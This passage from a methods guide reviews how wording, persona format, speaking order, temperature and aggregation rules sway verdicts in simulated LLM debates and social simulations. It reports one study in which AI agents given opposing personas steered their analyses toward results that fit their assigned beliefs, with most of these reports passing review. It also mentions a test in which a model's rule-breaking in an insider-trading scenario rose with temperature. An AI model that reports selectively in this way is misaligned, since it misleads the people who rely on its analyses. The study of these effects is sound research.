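| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
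| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The three texts differ in wording. The prose includes an instruction to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table have a separate instruction to be strategic and competitive. This difference alone cannot explain the result for GPT-5.2, which cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose, even though the table contains the same instruction as the list. It might explain the result for Gemini, which cooperated less with both the list and the table than with the prose. Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 19.3 points, and changing the format of the game history changed it by up to 6.2.

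Ye and colleagues also asked whether interaction makes an agent's sensitivity larger or smaller. They had each model play against four simple programs: one that copies its opponent's last move, one that chooses at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. They averaged the size of the persona effect over the four programs (*S*_fixed) and subtracted it from the size of the effect when two agents played each other (*S*_LLM):

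*A* = *S*_LLM − *S*_fixed

When *A* is positive, interaction amplifies the effect. For the change from prose to list, GPT-5.2's *S*_fixed was 0.271 and its *S*_LLM was 0.752, so *A* was 0.481. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude (0.462) and Gemini (0.287), but weakened it for DeepSeek (−0.088).

This pattern depends on which formats one compares. Changing from prose to a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against the fixed programs, but by only 1 point when two agents played each other. Interaction also greatly reduced the effect for Claude. Retaliation may partly explain this, since two agents that start by cooperating give each other no reason to stop, while a single early defection can provoke many more. Whatever the cause, a researcher cannot test personas one at a time and assume that the differences will be the same size in a debate.

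The second simulation was a small social network in which 100 agents spent 15 rounds posting, reposting, replying or staying silent. Each agent had a fixed opinion on AI regulation, rated on a five-point scale. One version of the persona was a bulleted list that gave the opinion as a number with a key to the scale, while the other gave the same information in prose. Ye and colleagues measured stance assortativity, which is 0 when agents interact across opinion groups as often as chance predicts and 1 when they interact only within their own group. Switching from the list to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini, but did not change it significantly with Claude or DeepSeek.

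GPT-5.2's agents almost always chose the same type of action under both formats (99.7 percent agreement), but they replied to or reposted the same author in only 55.1 percent of cases. The second figure is hard to interpret because it counts two decisions with no target as a mismatch, and repeating the same condition would presumably produce some mismatches too. The effect on the network is better evidence because it was measured by comparing averages over 30 runs per format. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the change in targets caused this effect.

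### Defensible choices in simulated surveys

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, varied several settings together in simulated surveys, where a model receives details about a person, such as age and gender, and answers a questionnaire as that person might. He simulated 85 real people who had completed two scales, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans. The 252 configurations he used differed in the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal detail, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately.

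The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate configuration, which used a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Part of this spread is noise. Cummins simulated each person once per configuration, and with 85 people, even the human correlation has a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.45. The spread was just as wide among configurations with temperature 0, which suggests that the settings contribute to it, but Cummins acknowledges that this does not measure variation within a configuration.

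In a second study, Cummins repeated part of a paper by Argyle and colleagues on American voters. The original simulation had reproduced the pattern of associations among the voters' answers with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 alternative configurations, and 53 gave enough usable answers for the full analysis. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so someone who tried only one could have judged the method a success or a failure, depending on which they chose. The settings that performed best here had done relatively poorly on the correlation in the first study, so a configuration that works for one task may not suit another.

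Cummins warns that these results may not carry over to simulations in which agents interact. One remedy he suggests is to choose a configuration on half of the human data and test it on the other half. Researchers who simulate debates usually can't do this because they have no verdict on the same dilemma from a comparable human panel. Without that benchmark, they cannot identify the best configuration and need to show results for all the defensible ones.

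### The TRAILS list and the audit card

Ye and colleagues compiled TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations, to help researchers find settings they might overlook. The taxonomy separates changes in how the agents receive a fixed setup (representation) from changes in the simulated system itself (design). The examples below apply it to the ventilator debate.

| Level | Dimension | Example in a moral debate |
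|---|---|---|
| Representation | Representational format | Persona as prose or as a list |
| Representation | Instruction hierarchy | Moral view before or after the voting instructions |
| Representation | Linguistic framing | "Withdraw" or "reallocate" a ventilator |
| Representation | Context representation | Earlier speeches as a transcript or as bullet points |
| Representation | Interaction sequencing | Who speaks first |
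| Design | Model substrate | Base model, temperature, seed |
| Design | Agent specification | The moral view and background of each persona |
| Design | Internal state and cognition | Whether agents reflect before voting |
| Design | Memory and temporality | Whether agents see every round or only the last |
| Design | Interaction protocol | Who may address whom, and when |
| Design | Intervention design | Whether and when a moderator steps in |
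| Design | Environment structure | Who can read whose speeches |
| Design | Population and scale | Number of seats and their division among views |

The TRAILS list does not separate arbitrary settings from substantive ones. Ye and colleagues treat the framing of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a representation choice that may legitimately affect cooperation, since framing affects people too. They treat the probability that an agent is active in a round as a design choice that should not affect whether an echo chamber forms. TRAILS also omits measurement, so anyone using it for a moral debate has to add the judge and the aggregation rule.

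The sorting happens in a second tool, the Social Simulation Audit Card. Ye and colleagues call a setting context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or in social theory, and context-irrelevant otherwise, which roughly matches substantive and arbitrary. The card has five steps:

1. State the claim, how far it should generalise, and what must stay the same for it to hold.
2. Place each planned change in TRAILS, decide whether it is context-relevant, and give the reason.
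3. Register the baseline, the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the tolerance before looking at results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim still meets its criterion.
5. Assign one of four outcomes.

A claim is *Robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *Scope-limited* if it holds under only some context-relevant conditions, for example if rule 2 wins only on panels that include a lawyer. It is *Implementation-sensitive* if a context-irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion, for example if rule 2 wins only when the personas are written in prose. If the tests are too few or too imprecise, the outcome is *Inconclusive*.

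Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own results for GPT-5.2. They classified the claim that agents cooperate stably as Implementation-sensitive. They classified the claim that the social network produces an echo chamber as Inconclusive, because they had not specified how much assortativity counts as an echo chamber. They also had not set a tolerance for cooperation, so they could not say whether the 6.2-point effect of the history format undermined the cooperation claim.

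### Checking persona wordings and near-duplicates

Before varying a persona's wording, the researcher must check that the versions express the same moral view. For example, a deontologist who "must never" use one patient to save another holds a different view from one who "gives great weight" to not doing so, because only the second can make an exception.

To check that different wordings of a persona express the same view, the researcher can first list the view's commitments, how strict each one is, and what the persona should leave open. Two or three people who know the view then read each wording without seeing the list and write down what it commits the agent to. If their lists differ between wordings, the researcher revises or drops a wording. A model's answers to comprehension questions, such as whether the persona allows exceptions, can also reveal ambiguous sentences, but they should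 not outweigh the human readers' interpretations.

The check must not use the debate's verdict. Del Giudice and Gangestad follow the same principle when they judge a doubtful biomarker by its correlations with other biomarkers and ignore its correlation with depression. Discarding a wording merely because the agents behave differently with it would also be a mistake. If people read the prose and list versions as the same instruction but the model acts on them differently, that difference is the fragility the analysis is meant to find.

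Options can also be too similar. Suppose a researcher has two independently written sets of personas, and rule 2 wins with set A but not with set B, so its survival rate is 50 percent. Adding eight versions of set A that change only a few synonyms would raise the rate to 90 percent, although they provide almost no new information. Adding eight near-copies of set B instead would lower it to 10 percent. The researcher can correct for this by grouping near-duplicates into families, then averaging within each family and across families, which gives 50 percent in all three cases. Asking several people to write personas independently from the same list of commitments should also produce more varied wordings than asking one model for ten paraphrases.

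Adding a setting that has no effect can make an analysis look more thorough than it is. If the agents' names make no difference, trying ten sets of names multiplies the number of specifications by ten but doesn't change the share in which the verdict holds. A verdict that holds in 900 of 1,000 specifications sounds more impressive than one that holds in 90 of 100, but the evidence may be the same.

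### Steering the result through the choice of specifications

Analysts can also steer the result of a multiverse analysis by choosing which settings to include, even when each exclusion sounds reasonable by itself. Suppose a full analysis has four persona wordings, three speaking orders and two base models, which makes 24 specifications. Rule 2 wins only with the first model and the first three wordings, which is 9 of 24 specifications, or 37.5 percent. If the analyst drops the second model because it is older, the rate rises to 9 of 12. If the analyst also drops the fourth wording because it is clumsy, the rate rises to 9 of 9. A critic who keeps only the second model would report 0 of 12.

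In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observed this kind of selection directly in AI agents analysing real datasets. The agents addressed four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and assigned each to 20 agents. All the agents received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

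The reports tended to match the agents' assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72 percent of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

According to the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Over the next nine rounds they tried increasingly different analyses, and in the end they tended to report a result that suited their persona. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries had distorted it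 and planned further controls. That suspicion was reasonable, but the other agent had no motive to raise it. Researchers may likewise examine a specification more closely when they dislike the verdict it produces.

Readers of the final reports could rarely have detected this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the reports to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per report, and the majority passed 31 (78 percent). Those reviewers saw structured summaries and often disagreed, so "no major error" is a fairly loose standard. Such a search is quick and cheap, at about 15 minutes and $1.68 per agent.

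Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses someone could have reported. Their m-value is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. For the immigration question, they compared the human teams' results with those of 4,392 specifications that had passed review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral personas. If the human results were typical draws from this collection, 5 percent would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did.

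The m-value depends on the collection of analyses behind it, so whoever assembles that collection can influence the result. Miao and colleagues built a second collection with a different model and software, and 93 percent of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is reassuring about the choice of model, although the same team designed both collections.

### What to register in advance

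In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues recommend that authors run a multiverse analysis of their own study, ideally as part of a preregistered plan. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in public before collecting the results. For a simulated debate, the plan should contain:

- the claim, the reference verdict, and the survival rate that would count for or against it;
- every setting to be varied, the exact text or value of each option, and whether it is arbitrary, substantive, disputed or uncertain, with a reason;
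- the settings that stay fixed, and the options and combinations left out, also with reasons;
- the outcome of the persona check, and the families of near-duplicates with their weights;
- the rules for refusals, unreadable ballots and unfinished debates;
- which results the researcher will pool, and which they will report separately because the setting is substantive, disputed or uncertain;
- all earlier trial runs on the same dilemma, and what they showed.

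It helps to have one person list the options and another judge them. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divide the work this way among AI agents when they test published papers. One agent lists the possible choices, another rates each choice as valid or invalid before any estimate exists, a third runs the valid combinations and a fourth checks the code. In three of the ten papers they tested, the second agent rated the paper's own main choice invalid. The original specification of a debate should therefore have to pass the same review as its alternatives. Gao and Xiao also found that AI analysts considered a narrower range of choices than human teams had on a similar task, so people should add to any list a model draws up.

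Registration protects less against selection in simulated debates than in surveys. A researcher can run debates privately for little money, see which settings favor the verdict they want, and then register only those. To limit this, the researcher can develop the prompts on a different dilemma and register the procedure before an independent person writes some of the persona wordings and draws the speaking orders and seeds.

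## How far each setting has moved moral verdicts in experiments

Three large experiments give a rough idea of which settings are worth varying. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran more than 30,000 debates on 1,000 Reddit dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separately tested single models on altered versions of such dilemmas. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested single models in scripted conversations with a user. Single-model results may not carry over to debates, because interaction enlarged some effects and shrank others in Ye and colleagues' repeated game.

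### Answering in parallel or in sequence

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran their debates on the posts on which Reddit commenters disagreed most, so their results describe contested cases. The agents had no moral personas and differed mainly in their base model. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict above all, and not to switch merely to agree.

The researchers compared two debate formats. In the parallel format, both agents answer at the same time, then read each other's verdict and explanation before the next round. These debates ran for up to four rounds. In the sequential format, the second agent reads the first agent's answer before giving its own.

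| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Changed its first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

The percentages for changed verdicts cover all 1,000 dilemmas, including those where the agents agreed in the first round. Only 33.9 percent of the debates between Claude and GPT went to a second round, so Claude changed its first verdict in most of the debates where the two initially disagreed. GPT changed its verdict in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini.

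GPT rarely changed its verdict, and this influenced the outcomes. In the first round, GPT blamed only the other party in 79 to 85 percent of the dilemmas, compared with about 55 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini. When either of them debated GPT, the final verdicts were distributed much like GPT's first ones. The outcome mostly reflects GPT's initial leaning, but a researcher who saw only the final verdicts might conclude that debate favors the narrator.

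GPT behaved very differently when the models spoke in sequence. Nearly 90 percent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, because GPT usually gave the same verdict, compared with only about 40 percent when GPT spoke first. Gemini was also quick to agree when it spoke second, and roughly 90 percent of those debates ended in one round with either partner.

The 40 percent figure is odd because Claude and GPT gave the same first verdict in 66.1 percent of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer, so Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading its verdict. Perhaps reading another model's verdict makes Claude more likely to disagree. Only the sequential prompt specified whether an agent would speak first or second, which may also have changed some verdicts.

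Speaking order also mattered with three agents, although nearly all of those debates reached agreement. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the panel blamed only the other party in more than 70 percent of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. A panel's verdict may therefore depend on which models speak consecutively, and a test that only reverses the speaking order could miss this.

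Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, at temperature 1. With 1,000 dilemmas, the sampling error on a percentage is about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain a gap between 90 and 40 percent. But a single run cannot show whether order changed the verdict on a particular dilemma.

Small, unplanned differences between experiments may also affect verdicts. In the first round, GPT blamed only the other party in 78.8 percent of its verdicts when debating Claude and 84.9 percent when debating Gemini, although it had not yet read anything its opponent had written. The gap is more than three times its standard error. One possible cause is the agent's name in the prompts, "Agent 1" or "Agent 2", but the researchers did not test this.

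### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarised these patterns with a statistical model that predicts an agent's next verdict. It gives every possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = θ + φ + α*S* + γ_prev *N*_prev + γ_within *N*_within

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ is the base model's general leaning towards *v*, and φ is how strongly the dilemma favors it.
- *S* is 1 if the agent gave *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia.
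- *N*_prev counts how often *v* appeared in earlier rounds, and γ_prev measures conformity to those verdicts.
- *N*_within counts how many agents have already given *v* in the current round, and γ_within measures conformity to them. In parallel debates this count is always zero.

The scores become probabilities the same way a language model's token scores do at temperature 1. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of *v* change when *S* goes from 0 to 1 or a count goes up by one. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The researchers estimated these odds ratios.

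| Base model | Own previous verdict | One verdict in earlier rounds | One verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent would choose "everyone at fault" 20 percent of the time. If another agent has just given that verdict in the same round, the probability rises to 70 percent for GPT and 57 percent for Gemini, and barely changes for Claude. It falls to 11 percent for DeepSeek, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested in an additional set of debates.

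The estimates help explain why GPT seemed to keep its own verdict in parallel debates but adopt its partner's in sequential ones. In a parallel debate, GPT has already given a verdict by the time it reads its partner's. Its own verdict then multiplies the odds that it gives the same verdict again by 8.31, while its partner's verdict from the previous round multiplies the odds that it agrees by only 1.30. A GPT agent that speaks second in a sequential debate has no earlier verdict to repeat in round one, and the verdict it has just read multiplies the odds that it agrees by 9.20. Asking agents for a private verdict before a debate may therefore change the debate if they can see that verdict later.

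The odds ratios depend on how the statistical model is built. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed each debate its own random tendency towards a verdict, GPT's odds ratios fell to 6.2 for same-round conformity and 6.1 for inertia. Claude's same-round odds ratio fell to 0.82, which suggests a tendency to disagree, though one too slight to explain the drop from 66 to 40 percent. Another version, which let inertia and conformity interact, fitted the data better than the main one. The ranking of GPT, Claude and Gemini on inertia and on same-round conformity was the same in all three versions, so it is more reliable than the odds ratios themselves.

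"Conformity" here may reflect persuasion rather than thoughtless copying. Agents read each other's explanations along with the verdicts, but the statistical model includes only the verdicts, so a persuasive argument could produce the same odds ratio as a verdict alone.

### The goals in the prompt

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also changed the goals they gave the agents in parallel debates. Removing the goals did not affect how often agents changed their verdicts. A "balanced" prompt made agreement as important as correctness, and an "adversarial" prompt made convincing the opponent the main goal. The table shows how often debates ended without agreement.

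| Pair | Original goals | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

All three models changed their verdicts more often with the balanced prompt. GPT's rate rose the most but was still the lowest. Agreement also became more common, except between Claude and Gemini, although the paper states that it did not increase. Deadlocks between GPT and Gemini fell by more than half.

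Placing a model in a debate can change its verdict before it reads any argument. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27 percent of dilemmas when it judged alone, and in 51 to 52 percent when it gave its first answer in a parallel debate. Its first answer in the debate matched its solo answer on only 53 to 54 percent of dilemmas, compared with 85 to 87 percent for GPT. The shift in Gemini's verdicts is unlikely to be due to chance, because three separate solo runs produced almost identical totals. A researcher who compares Gemini's solo verdicts with its verdicts after a debate could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of the discussion.

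Debates with smaller models suggest that models can change their verdicts often without reaching agreement. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in about 45 percent of dilemmas, more often than any other model, but 28 to 31 percent of its debates never reached agreement. The larger Llama 3.1 70B failed to reach agreement in 8 to 15 percent of its debates.

### Retelling the dilemma

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested single models on altered versions of 2,939 Reddit posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models judged the results at temperature 0.4. Three rewrites were surface edits, such as deleting an unimportant sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but removed references to Reddit, while the other used the third person, so that "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about a partner and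 "the main person". The other six added or replaced a sentence intended to sway the judgment, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed with the narrator.

Surface edits flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, the added sentences 10.8 percent, and changes in point of view 24.3 percent. The third-person version flipped more verdicts than the first-person one (27.3 against 21.3 percent). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare these figures with a noise floor of 8.3 percent, the share of unaltered dilemmas on which three runs of the same model did not all agree. The table also includes two prompt changes, which they tested on a smaller sample.

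| Model | Three runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

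Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than chance does, but their noise floor and flip rates measure different things. The noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip means that one run on the altered text differs from the most common verdict in those three. A chance disagreement is more likely among three runs than in that single comparison.

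If a dilemma has two competing verdicts and the model gives the less common one with probability *q*, three runs fail to agree with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is small, this is about 3*q*, and a new run differs from the majority with a probability close to *q*, or about a third as often. When *q* is one half, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, a ratio of two-thirds. A comparable noise floor would therefore be roughly a third to two-thirds of 8.3 percent, or 2.8 to 5.5 percent.

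By that standard, surface edits did change some verdicts. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was 7.3 percent against a comparable floor of 1.3 to 2.6 percent. For DeepSeek, the floor is 4.5 to 8.9 percent, so chance might explain all of its 8.2 percent flip rate. The rewriting model also made some unintended changes, which one reviewer found in 19 of 100 altered dilemmas and a second reviewer found in 8.

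The effect of point of view is well above either version of the noise floor, but the prompt and verdict labels changed along with the narration. The original posts came with a prompt that mentioned Reddit and used the forum's own labels, while the retold versions came with a more neutral prompt and labels such as "main person at fault". Some of the 24.3 percent may be due to these changes. To separate the causes, a researcher could keep the story fixed and change only the labels.

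Adding a self-defence to the narrator's account backfired, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across all the dilemmas. In a post about questioning a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, the rewrite replaced the narrator's closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share by 4.3 points. Unlike details such as the weather, other people's opinions might be relevant evidence, so a verdict that changes in response to them is not clearly a mistake.

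The rewrites also tended to flip verdicts more often on dilemmas where a model's verdicts already varied between repeated runs. On a subset of 200 dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the correlation between this variation and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The effect of a setting therefore depends on the dilemma, and a wording change that flips a quarter of verdicts on contested posts may flip almost none on easy ones.

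### Changing how the model gives its verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changes to the prompt on 1,200 texts. With the standard prompt, the model gives a verdict and then explains it. One alternative reverses that order, and another moves the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. A third contains only the dilemma, with no instructions.

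On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions flipped 22.5 percent. The second change flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's. Removing the instructions changed the verdict 55 percent of the time, but part of that is error by the coding model, which overused "no verdict".

According to the abstract, only 35.7 percent of cases had the same verdict across "all three protocols", but this figure seems to include the prompt without instructions. When the researchers compared only the three structured prompts on unaltered dilemmas, 35.2 percent of verdicts changed. That is still a lot of instability for prompts that contain the same moral information, but much less than the 64.3 percent implied by the abstract.

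Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the choice of prompt matters more than any other factor they tested. This is hard to judge because they did not test the prompts and the rewrites on the same set of dilemmas. The smaller set has 1,200 texts, with equal numbers from four verdict categories based on GPT-4.1's first answers. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The smaller set therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts, which probably raises its flip rates.

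Prompt changes and story rewrites also tended to shift verdicts in opposite directions. Changing the prompt cleared the narrator in 1,715 cases where the standard prompt had assigned blame, and did the reverse in only 395. Rewriting the story turned a cleared narrator into a blamed one in 5,426 cases, and did the reverse in 3,283. Random variation can also favor one direction if most verdicts start on the same side, but it would not easily explain these opposite effects.

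Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking, and report an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent. In the three models whose reasoning they could read, verdicts were less stable when the reasoning showed signs of checking or reconsidering. Verdicts matched across prompts in 37.9 percent of scenarios where the models rechecked their reasoning under every prompt, compared with 76.2 percent where they never did. The models tended to recheck the same scenarios, so harder dilemmas probably led to both the rechecking and the instability.

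### Order and number of turns in newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. Tennant and colleagues tested newer ones (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one model at a time advising a scripted user. They varied which consideration came last and whether the considerations arrived together or one at a time. Any debate must also fix these two settings, although the study does not replicate the debates.

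The researchers used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one consideration for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the considerations, whether the user gave them in one message or two, whether the user stated a preference, and whether another remark followed. With four models, this produced 48,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer from −1 (definitely do not act) to 1 (definitely act). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time, while the humans matched each other 94 percent of the time.

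Reversing the order of the considerations changed whether a model recommended the action in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting them across two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 percent. The later consideration tended to have more influence. In two-message conversations, all four models were significantly less likely to recommend the action when the consideration against it came second. When both considerations were in one message, reversing them had no significant effect on the average rating.

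Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation with one seed at temperature 0, which does not guarantee identical answers, so their results don't show how much of these percentages is random variation. Errors by the rating model would also produce some apparent changes. The preference for the last consideration is harder to explain as noise, because random errors should not consistently favor whichever came second.

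Irrelevant remarks had little effect on average. After a comment about the beautiful weather, the average rating changed by at most 0.027 on the two-point scale. Tennant and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an average change of less than 0.20 as negligible. That limit is generous, because they count the effect of the user's stated preference as a failure even though it shifted average ratings by only 0.04 to 0.13 in the GPT and Gemini models. The changes after irrelevant remarks were smaller than even those shifts.

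Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average close to zero. If a weather remark turned ten recommendations from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the average might not change. Tennant and colleagues report how often reversing the order flipped a recommendation, but give only average changes for irrelevant remarks, so the two results are not directly comparable. A flip rate for the weather remarks would also have given a rough noise floor.

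A model that always gave the same answer would pass all of these tests. To rule this out, Tennant and colleagues added a control in which the user raised a new, relevant consideration. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these messages, with instructions to challenge the model's latest advice with a time limit or a physical obstacle. In one conversation, Claude had advised a hotel guest to expose the management's abuses. The guest then said that armed guards would search everyone's devices on departure. Claude advised the guest to memorise the details and report them after getting home.

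The new considerations moved average ratings by up to 0.66 in the everyday dilemmas, far more than the irrelevant remarks did. Claude was the least responsive model. In the dilemmas about AI agents, a new reason to act moved its average rating by only 0.15. Some of these changes may reflect deference to the user, because the messages often ended with a question leading toward the opposite advice. But deference probably explains only a small part, because a stated preference by itself moved the ratings very little.

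The same control would be useful in a debate. A researcher who finds that a verdict stays the same through every change of order and wording should also add a fact that ought to change it, such as a second delivery of ventilators. If the panel still reaches the same verdict, the stability may only mean that the agents are not responding to the case.

### Persona wording and temperature

None of these three experiments tests whether equivalent wordings of a moral persona lead to different verdicts. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used personas with different moral profiles to study persuasion in debates, but those personas differed in substance, not just wording. The best evidence on format comes from Ye and colleagues' repeated game, but its large effects may not carry over to a moral debate. An agent whose persona has strict commitments might conform less than the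 agents in the Reddit debates, which had no moral view to defend.

The three experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of temperature, because each kept it fixed, at 1 for the Reddit debates, 0.4 for the altered dilemmas and 0 for the conversations. Comparing their results would not isolate that effect, since the models and tasks differed too. The insider-trading test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* shows that temperature can greatly affect moral behavior, at least for DeepSeek V3.1. A higher temperature could make the first verdicts in a debate more varied and so leave more disputes to resolve, but these experiments do not test that.

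### Effect sizes and gaps

The figures in the table use several measures, including flip rates, agreement rates and average ratings, so readers cannot rank the settings by the size of the figures.

| Setting | Evidence from | Measured effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Debates | 0.6% to 41.2% of first verdicts changed in parallel debates | Older models, with no moral personas |
| Parallel or sequential turns | Debates | Claude and GPT agreed in round 1 in 66% of parallel debates, and in about 40% or 90% of sequential ones | One run per dilemma, and the prompts also differed |
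| Speaking order | Debates | About 90% of debates ended in round 1 with Claude first, 40% with GPT first | No flip rate for individual dilemmas |
| Goals in the prompt | Debates | Deadlocks between GPT and Gemini ranged from 7.3% to 23.9% | Tested only in parallel debates |
| Solo or debate prompt | Single model and first round of debates | Gemini blamed only the other party in 27% of solo verdicts and 51–52% in debates | Which part of the prompt matters |
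| Surface edits to the dilemma | Single model | 7.5% of verdicts flipped | Published noise floor is not comparable |
| Point of view | Single model | 24.3% flipped | Labels and prompt also changed |
| Explanation before verdict | Single model | 22.8% flipped | Sample has extra fragile cases |
| Instructions in system message | Single model | 22.5% flipped | Sample has extra fragile cases |
| No instructions | Single model | 55% differed | Includes coding errors |
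| Order of considerations | Single model | 13–22% of recommendations changed | No noise floor |
| One message or two | Single model | 10–24% of recommendations changed | No noise floor |
| Irrelevant remark | Single model | Average rating changed by at most 0.027 on a two-point scale | No flip rate |
| New relevant consideration | Single model | Average rating changed by up to 0.66 on the same scale | Messages also pressed the model to change its advice |
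| Persona format | Two agents in a repeated game | Cooperation changed by up to 78 points | Effect on moral debates |
| Temperature | Single model in a trading test | Rule-breaking rose from 5.3% to 53.3% in DeepSeek V3.1 | Effect on moral debates |

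## Recomputing the verdict under different aggregation rules

A researcher has to run new debates to test a new speaking order or persona wording, but testing a new aggregation rule usually takes much less computation because the rule only processes the agents' final positions. If the researcher has saved every agent's full ranking of the options, and ideally a numerical rating of each, a short program can apply all the rules to the same finished debates. Any difference between the verdicts comes from the rules, since the ballots are identical.

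In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) built a module that applies several voting rules to ranked ballots from language models, and tested it on multiple-choice exams. They also surveyed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most let a single agent decide or counted only first choices. A system that saves only first choices cannot be used for most of the comparisons below. Zohny's ventilator ballots, for example, allow a simple count or a threshold, but not any rule that uses second choices. Even the threshold needs careful wording, because Rule 2 won four of six votes, which satisfies "at least two-thirds" but not "more than two-thirds".

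### Six rules and nine seats

Six rules cover most of what a researcher would want to compare:

- Plurality: the option with the most first choices wins.
- Runoff: the two options with the most first choices go through to a second count, in which each ballot goes to whichever of the two it ranks higher.
- Borda count: with three options, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. The option with the most points wins.
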